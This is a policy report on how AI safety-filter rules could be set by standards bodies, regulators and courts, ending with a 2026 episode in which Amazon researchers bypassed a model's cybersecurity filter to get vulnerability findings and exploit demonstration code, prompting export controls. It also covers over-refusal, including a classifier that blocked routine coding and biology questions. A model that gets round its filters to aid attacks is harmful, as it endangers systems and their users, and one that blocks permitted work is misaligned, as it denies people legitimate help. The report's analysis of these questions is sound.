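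The ISO and IEC definition of consensus lets the committee's leaders decide which interests are concerned, which parts of them are important, and whether opposition has been sustained. If independent security researchers objected to a rule against writing exploits, the leaders could conclude that the researchers were too small a part of the affected interests, record the objection and carry on. If the leaders decide that opposition has been sustained, they have to try in good faith to resolve it, but they can still approve the rule if they fail.

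National bodies can appeal within eight weeks of a decision. An appeal about a draft has to involve a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC. The appeal can go as far as the organisation's council, and work on the standard continues in the meantime. ANSI requires standards developers to offer appeals on procedure, including whether they gave a technical issue a fair hearing, and lets them decide whether to hear other appeals.

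In formal ISO and IEC votes, a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with comments "of a technical nature". This rule makes sense for the dimensions of a screw thread, but a country that thought a filter policy was too hard on researchers, or too soft on hate speech, would have to present its objection as a technical defect. If the committee's leaders did not accept the comment as technical and the two sides could not agree, the organisation's management board would take up the dispute.

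### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

US agencies can make a standard binding through incorporation by reference. An agency writes a regulation, usually after notice and comment, that requires companies to follow a named standard. The standard then has the force of law, even though the regulation doesn't reproduce its text. The regulation covers only the edition it names, so if a committee updated its filter standard in response to a new model, companies would still be legally bound by the old edition until the agency changed its rule. The practice has also led to court cases about whether the public must have free access to standards that have become law.

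In the EU, legislators set "essential requirements" for a product, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the details. Once the Commission has published a reference to the resulting "harmonised standard", a product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company can ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way. CEN and CENELEC's *Voting policy* sets separate approval criteria for work that the Commission has requested. The AI Act uses this system, although the standards are late.

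The regulation behind the system (European Union, 2012) advises legislators to define the essential requirements precisely, so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. This applies directly to filters, because a law that only told AI companies to prevent "unacceptable cyber risk" would leave a committee to decide what was unacceptable.

Even if no law mentions a standard, buyers can require it in contracts, and US courts can treat it as evidence of reasonable care in negligence suits. Compliance is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios, even though most tugboat owners did not supply them. An AI company that followed a weak filter standard could be held liable for the same reason.

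### Standards that require a policy without writing one

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international management standard for AI. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and review its performance. Auditors can certify compliance. The standard does not list the requests that a filter should block. A company that lets its model write exploits and one that forbids it could both be certified if they had assessed the risks and followed their own procedures.

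The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, addresses dangerous capabilities at a similarly general level. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a frontier safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds for cyber risk are hard to set and evaluate. Even if members shared a threshold, each company would still have to write its own rules on penetration testing.

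Management standards are easier to agree on than rules about what a filter should block. A hospital, a bank and an AI developer can all accept a duty to assess risks, but they might argue for years over which vulnerability searches to allow. An auditor can certify that a policy exists and that staff follow it, but that gives outsiders no reason to think the policy is good.

### A scale for scoring jailbreaks

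In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the jailbreak severity scale that it is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
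- Breadth is how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that offers no capability gain goes straight to CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but can't lower it.

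Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be level zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw, so readers need a score's date to interpret it.

The scale would help companies and governments discuss an incident in the same terms. It also contains value judgements. Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak's low breadth can be offset by how easy it is to find, and the one-way adjustment favours caution. The scale only rates failures against an existing policy, so a company could reduce its count of serious jailbreaks by prohibiting less. For example, searching source code for vulnerabilities has not required a jailbreak since Fable 5.1.

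Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and hopes to turn it into an agreed standard. So far the company has invited comments by email. To become an American National Standard, the scale would need an accredited developer, a balanced group of voters and written answers to objections. The security researchers who report jailbreaks would then have a right to take part.

### A benchmark built on a list of hazards

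MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, built its AILuminate benchmark around 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, defamation, privacy, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. Testers send prompts in these categories to an AI system, and evaluators judge whether its answers break the benchmark's rules. Anyone writing a filter policy must first decide which harms it covers, and these categories amount to a shared draft of that decision. Most of the categories belong to content gates.

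MLCommons tested 39 systems with ordinary prompts and with jailbreaks. No system earned the top safety grade, Excellent, and only three were graded Very Good. Under jailbreaks, 35 systems received lower grades, with 29 dropping one level and six dropping two. The consortium withheld the names of the systems, so buyers could not use these results to choose between products.

A grade of Very Good means that a system did somewhat better than a reference system. This is useful for comparing products but doesn't settle how many harmful answers the public should tolerate. A system that refused every request would also get a perfect score on a test of only hazardous prompts, so testers need to include harmless requests to assess a filter properly.

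### China's national standard

China's standard on generative AI does test for both kinds of error. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, a state-run technical committee, managed the work. The 41 drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no consumer group.

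The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Its reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with these minimums for each risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
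| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

Providers should update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly, so the material used to apply the standard can change quickly while the standard stays the same. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 test questions, which leaves providers to decide what the other 870 or more should cover.

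At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. This figure applies to the model's output before any further processing, so it doesn't measure the filter. Providers must also screen users' requests with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

Two more question banks test refusals. One holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and health. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, testers draw 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy describes the trade-off between refusing too much and too little only in words.

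Even with these numbers, the provider still decides much of the policy, because it has to write its own criteria for recognising each risk. "Harming the national image", for example, could be read broadly or narrowly. The list also has few capability gates. It doesn't explicitly mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the clauses on national security and illegal content might cover them.

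The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but providers have good reason to follow it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the draft requirements supported binding regulations from 2023. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces the standard's 2024 forerunner, under which providers were to assess their own compliance and submit the results when they registered a service. However, the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the cutthroat competition between Chinese AI companies.

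### Expertise and authority over values

Pooled expertise would greatly improve some parts of a filter policy. Anthropic's July rule on vulnerabilities depended on what other widely available models could find. A committee that included rival developers and independent testers could determine this more reliably than Anthropic alone. It could also agree on a common set of harmful and harmless requests for testing filters, so that a claim of "60% fewer false positives" meant the same thing from every company.

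However, the most useful knowledge may be the hardest to share, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their test results and traffic private and security reasons not to reveal what attackers try. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* draws on experts from academia, industry and government, but reviews its material carefully before publication because the details could help attackers. An open committee has to publish its drafts for comment. Publishing drafts looks manageable for cybersecurity, where Anthropic has already published detailed categories, but it would be riskier for biology, because a precise list of what to block could show someone which steps in making a pathogen matter most.

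The objection about authority is harder to meet. Standards committees are unelected, and no legislature has authorised one to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one missed cyberattack. Technical expertise can't answer that question. The same concern underlies the EU's advice that legislators define essential requirements precisely, so that the aims are settled before the committee starts work.

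Defenders of standards bodies can reply that committees have always made such choices. A standard for fire doors implies a view on how much money a life is worth, and most people are content to leave that judgment to engineers. The procedures also give the public some protection. ANSI has to reject a standard that is contrary to the public interest, and an ISO or IEC committee member can appeal on grounds of safety, health or the environment. A balanced committee that has to answer objections has a better claim to make these choices than a single company.

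This reply works best where people agree on what the harm is. Almost everyone wants to stop ransomware, just as almost everyone wants fire doors to stop fires, so a committee on cybersecurity filters would mostly argue about methods and tradeoffs. An expert committee on hate speech or election falsehoods has no agreed aim.

TC260 could write a content standard because the Chinese state had already decided most of what content to prohibit. Conventus Law found that the draft standard's prohibitions generally matched those in existing rules on online content. An American committee drafting a filter for election falsehoods would have no comparable list of prohibitions. It would have to choose between competing political values itself, or write a standard vague enough to leave that choice to each company.

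## How would a government agency write one by notice and comment?

Unlike a standards committee, an agency can get authority from voters, through a legislature, to settle disputes about values. US agencies normally exercise this authority through notice and comment, a procedure Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946.

### From statute to final rule

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and Congress has passed no statute on AI safety filters. If it passed one telling the Commerce Department to require "reasonable safeguards" against the use of AI models in cyberattacks, the department could propose a filter policy to carry out that instruction.

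The agency would start by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the notice to cite the agency's legal authority and give either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Agencies usually publish the full draft with a long explanation. Courts also expect them to disclose the technical studies behind the draft so that critics can check them.

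Anyone can then send comments. The APA sets no minimum period, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §553*, the Act requires only a short statement of the agency's reasons. Courts have interpreted the Act as also requiring the agency to answer every significant comment, roughly one that would give it a reason to change the rule if correct. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one such comment.

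The White House reviews significant rules twice, before the agency proposes them and before it issues them, and looks closely at their costs and benefits. Each review can take 90 days, or longer with an extension. A 2025 executive order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they add one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, avoided that requirement for a January chip rule because the rule mainly benefited national security. An agency could probably avoid it for a filter rule on cyberattacks too, but would have a much weaker case for a rule on hate speech.

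A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For rules with large economic effects, the delay is 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider overturning them.

### What courts check

A company or person harmed by the rule can sue. The court asks whether the agency had the authority to make the rule and followed the procedure, and whether its decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case on arbitrariness, from 1983, the Reagan administration had cancelled a requirement that cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected the cancellation because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

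Judges can uphold an agency's rule even if they would have chosen differently, as long as the agency looked at the evidence and explained how it led to its choice. For example, a filter rule that tolerated a 1% miss rate could survive even if the judge would have preferred 2%.

For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that doctrine. Judges now have to find the best interpretation themselves, although an agency's expertise may still persuade them. If a statute required safeguards against "assistance with cyberattacks", a court would decide whether that phrase covered a penetration test that the system's owner had authorised.

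*Loper Bright* left Congress free to give an agency discretion explicitly, for example by telling it to require "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures. A court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave good reasons. The Commerce Department's rules would therefore be much more likely to survive a challenge if the statute told the department to determine which cyber capabilities need restricting than if it banned "dangerous assistance" and left the department to interpret the phrase.

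Another doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. A rule on what AI models may tell the public might well count as such a decision.

### Rules that skip the comments

Several exemptions let an agency act without asking the public first:

| Exemption | When it applies | Possible use for a filter rule |
|---|---|---|
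| Good cause | Notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and the agency explains why | Responding to a new jailbreak that attackers are already using |
| Military or foreign affairs | The rule involves a military or foreign affairs function | Limiting what foreign users can get from a US model |
| Guidance | The agency explains its view of the law, or its general policy, without creating new duties | Advising companies on which cyber requests to block |
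| Export control law | The rule falls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requiring a licence to give foreign users access to a powerful model |

Courts interpret good cause narrowly, and an agency that has known about a problem for a year will struggle to call it an emergency. The foreign affairs exemption applies only "to the extent" that a rule involves a foreign affairs function, according to govinfo's *Rule making*, and it is a poor fit for a filter on American programmers' questions. In March 2025, the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function, but courts do not have to agree.

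The government used its export control powers in November 2026 to restrict remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately and the agency can revise it after reading the comments. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

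Comments could still change the details. The rule requires a licence above a specific amount of computing power, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on that threshold. But data centres that already serve the affected customers have only 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The bureau would have 29 days after the comment period closed to revise the rule before that deadline.

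The bureau's January chip rule cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts such rules from advance notice, public participation and the 30-day wait. The same section also exempts them from the APA's provisions on court review, so a company that considered an export rule arbitrary could not sue under the APA.

It is also unclear who is accountable for the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, but commenters have to send their objections to the Bureau.

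Before November, the bureau handled remote access through guidance. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule considerably narrows that position. An AI company that designed its filters around an agency's informal advice would run the same risk of the agency changing its position.

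### Turning Fable 5's categories into a regulation

Suppose the Commerce Department, under the imaginary statute, proposed Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories from July 2026 as a binding rule for all frontier models. It could not simply copy them, because Anthropic only "aims" to block every prohibited use, and a company can fall short of an aim. Someone will always find a jailbreak, so a regulation that required developers to block every prohibited request would put them all in breach on the first day.

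The department would have to publish an acceptable error rate and a way to measure it. It would also have to say which models the rule covers, what counts as an exploit, and what proof of permission a penetration tester must show.

A rule requiring every company to block requests that score above 1% wouldn't work well, because one company's classifier might give a score of 1% to requests that another's scores at 5%. The agency would do better to limit the share of harmful requests that a filter misses and the share of harmless ones that it blocks, measured with the same test for every company.

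To be 95% confident that a filter misses less than 1% of harmful requests, a tester would need to see it catch 299 independent ones in a row. A filter that missed 1% would have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones.

#### Evidence for the threshold

The threshold is again B/(B + H), where B is the cost of a wrongful block and H is the harm that a correct block prevents. A company can choose these values privately, but the department would have to defend them in public. If it estimated B at $5 of a programmer's time and H at $500 on average, the threshold would be 5/505, or about 1%.

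A security company submits a comment with evidence that attackers could get the same help elsewhere four times out of five, so a block prevents only $100 of harm on average. This raises the threshold to 5/105, or 4.8%. A group of hospitals comments that a wrongful block during a ransomware attack costs far more than $5. If including such cases doubles the average cost to $10, the threshold rises to 10/110, or 9.1%.

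The department could reject both comments, but it would have to explain why. H would be the hardest number to defend, because a few rare disasters might account for most of the harm and nobody has good data on how often they will happen. Courts accept a good deal of uncertainty if the agency admits it and explains how it dealt with it.

Much of the evidence would have to come from the companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets commenters submit a confidential version of a comment along with a public one, and a filter rule could use the same arrangement. But the more the department relied on the confidential versions, the harder it would be for outsiders to challenge its numbers. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their filters to pass, while keeping them secret would prevent critics from judging whether they were any good. The department could publish the method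 and a sample of the questions, and withhold the rest.

During the comment period, Anthropic might welcome a rule that resembled its own policy, because its rivals would have to do most of the retraining. Penetration testers would object to the high-risk category, which covers much of their daily work. Developers that let people download their models would point out that users can remove the filter. Civil liberties groups would probably oppose any government list of forbidden questions.

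#### Changing the rule when the models change

Anthropic's July rule on vulnerability searches depends on what other models can find. A regulation would have to say which models count and as of what date, and the list would soon be outdated. Anthropic relaxed its own rule within two months.

The department would have to go through notice and comment again to do the same. If the White House took the full 90 days for each of its two reviews and the comment period lasted 60, those steps would take 240 days, plus the time to draft the proposal and answer the comments. A rule that relaxes a restriction can take effect at once, according to FindLaw's *Rule making*, but a stricter one normally has to wait another 30 days.

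A new model could be released before the agency finishes the rule. A final rule may differ from the proposal, but only in ways that commenters could reasonably have anticipated. If the new model made the proposed categories obsolete, the agency might have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

Some of this delay is avoidable. The rule could permit any search that at least three models on general sale can already carry out. It would become more permissive as models improved, without an amendment, although someone would have to keep testing them. The rule could also let the department grant temporary waivers. Any interested person can petition for a change, but the department may refuse.

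An agency can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the bureau did not formally rescind it until 18 months later, in the November chip rule. In the meantime, companies had to rely on an announcement that contradicted the published regulation.

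### Stating a goal or prescribing the filter

The department could avoid many of these amendments by writing a less detailed rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, distinguish principle-based regulation, which sets broad goals, from rule-based regulation, which gives specific instructions. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A requirement for cybersecurity filters could fall at several points along it:

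| Possible wording | Who fills in the details | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to stop the model from giving significant help with cyberattacks | The company, subject to later review by the agency or a court | A company can't be sure in advance that it complies |
| Miss no more than 1% of harmful requests and block no more than 2% of harmless ones on the agency's test | The company designs the filter, and the agency designs the test | A filter can do well on the test and badly against real attackers |
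| Block all requests to write exploits, except from verified users | The agency | The list goes out of date, and companies may do nothing beyond it |

The second wording states an outcome but is still a specific rule. The agency decides how many errors to tolerate, which is a value judgement Congress authorised it to make. Companies remain free to choose their own classifiers and categories, so the people who know the system do the engineering.

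Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and moving towards specific rules as regulators gain expertise. They assume, among other things, that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

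The first assumption is weaker for cybersecurity, where detailed categories are now public, than for biology, where Anthropic was still rewriting its filter in summer 2026. An agency could reasonably set error rates for cybersecurity filters first and keep biology filters under a general duty for longer.

Andrew Freedman goes further, arguing in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place" will not work, because AI changes faster than any law. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers as the alternative. His objection is strong against the third wording in the table, but an agency could keep the second wording for years while companies rewrote their filters every month.

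A broad principle still lets the company choose the threshold until somebody challenges it. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so oversight needs capable staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed government testing requirement, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

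### The First Amendment

The US Constitution's free speech protection restricts the government but not private companies. Anthropic may refuse lawful questions about hacking or elections, but a federal rule requiring the same refusals would have to survive a constitutional challenge.

An agency would have the least legal freedom when writing rules for content gates. Hate speech is mostly lawful in the United States, as are many false statements about politics. A rule that restricts lawful speech because of its content normally has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few rules pass that test. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive, digitally altered election content. The government can ban child sexual abuse images and obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. It can also restrict children's access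 to some material that adults may see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography websites to check visitors' ages.

#### Whose speech is a model's answer?

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views.

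An AI company could argue that its own case is stronger. It trains a model to follow a written account of how the model should behave, so a government filter policy would replace the company's editorial judgement with an official one. An opponent could cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where she asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it hands the removal of "hateful" posts to an AI tool. A model's answer to a question that no employee has seen is even further from the work of a human editor. The written filter policy seems more likely to count as the company's speech than any single answer does.

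In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued after he died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, and she allowed most of the claims to proceed. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter a great deal to a filter rule, because people may have a right to read an answer even if nobody counts as its speaker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the case.

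#### Speech that helps someone commit a crime

An agency has more freedom to write rules for capability gates because cyberattacks are conduct, and the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court even allowed Congress to ban giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice on peaceful activities. But that law applies to people who knowingly help a listed group, and a filter usually has no information about who is asking or why.

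Courts have disagreed about how far free-speech law protects computer code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court panel held that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, and that the government could not require people to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. An agency defending a rule on exploits would rely on *Corley*, and its opponents would use the reasoning in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

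An agency would find the safety margin especially hard to defend. Even an accurate filter can stop about 100 lawful requests for each harmful one. A company is free to choose that ratio, but the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. The agency could reply that a more lenient test applies because its rule is about what code does, and that verified professionals can still get the help they need. This reply is fairly strong for a rule against writing working ransomware, but much weaker for one that also blocks general explanations of how ransomware spreads.

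Officials can't escape these limits by threatening companies in private. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it because it advocated for gun rights. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could pursue its claim, because officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. The ruling could be read to cover any threat that makes an AI company filter lawful answers, or only threats that punish a viewpoint, which would exclude a demand to block exploit code because it doesn't target a viewpoint.

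### US law in December 2026

No US agency appears to have made a rule on what AI safety filters must block. The November chip rule restricts hardware, and the rescinded controls on model weights did not cover filters either. California has come closer with a 2025 statute that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but leaves most of the protocol's design to them.

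Congress is considering much broader powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a broad principle, so companies would have written their own filter policies and defended them afterwards. By December, three serious bills were under consideration, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

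Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills, also relies on private verifiers.

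The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. The Institute for Security and Technology offers some support for direct government testing. It notes that there are only about five frontier labs, and that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors.

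Under both bills, a regulator would mainly decide whether a company may release a model. It could require a particular filter as a condition of release, and might do so in private negotiations with one company. The SAFE AI Act's standards are closer to a filter policy that applies to everyone. Such standards, if binding, would normally go through notice and comment unless Congress exempted them.

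Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, but they see its timetable as the biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so officials could stop a model long before they had published the standards it had to meet. They did something similar in June 2026, when they used export controls against Fable 5 without any public rule on filters.

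## How has the US government shaped filters without making a rule?

The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. By the time officials lifted them, Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier and promised to let the government test its most advanced future models before release. The government had also chosen which organisations could use the less restricted Mythos 5. The public had no chance to comment on any of this. Officials have since tried to influence AI companies' safeguards through a voluntary review process and an accord. The Pentagon had already pressured Anthropic through its contracts.

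### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that the government did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

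On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

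The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, to help review the finding. The NSA replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details.

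At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

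Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

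For those few days in June, the government decided who was exempt from Fable's filters, a decision a company normally makes when it writes a filter policy.

### What changed in the filter

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may produce information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles unreported bypasses.

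The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models and safeguards, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the filter that had led the department to restrict the model.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase. Within days, some users were complaining about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier probably didn't cause the biology complaints, because the original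 filter already sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic considers the reported bypass minor because it reached only into the filter's safety margin. A developer with a wide margin has more rules that people can bypass. If a rival's filter had allowed the same vulnerability searches, Amazon could not have reported a bypass. Officials who treat every bypass as equally serious therefore give companies a reason to narrow their margins, which is presumably the opposite of what the officials want.

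Much of what Amazon's researchers got the model to do in June was allowed less than three months later. Fable 5.1 let every user search for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits.

### Could weaker models do the same work?

Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

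If this is right, blocking those requests prevents very little harm. Fable 5 now sends them to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work unless its own filters blocked them. The new classifier would mostly inconvenience programmers.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

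Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon found. A weaker model can match a stronger one on easy flaws and still do far worse on hard ones. Administration officials said the bypass unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. A good test would use the same bypass on hard targets and compare the results with those of other models. Anthropic's account describes no such test, and the company says the government's letter gave no specifics.

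### The government's reasons

Lutnick's concern in his letter of 12 June was that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters. News reports also mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

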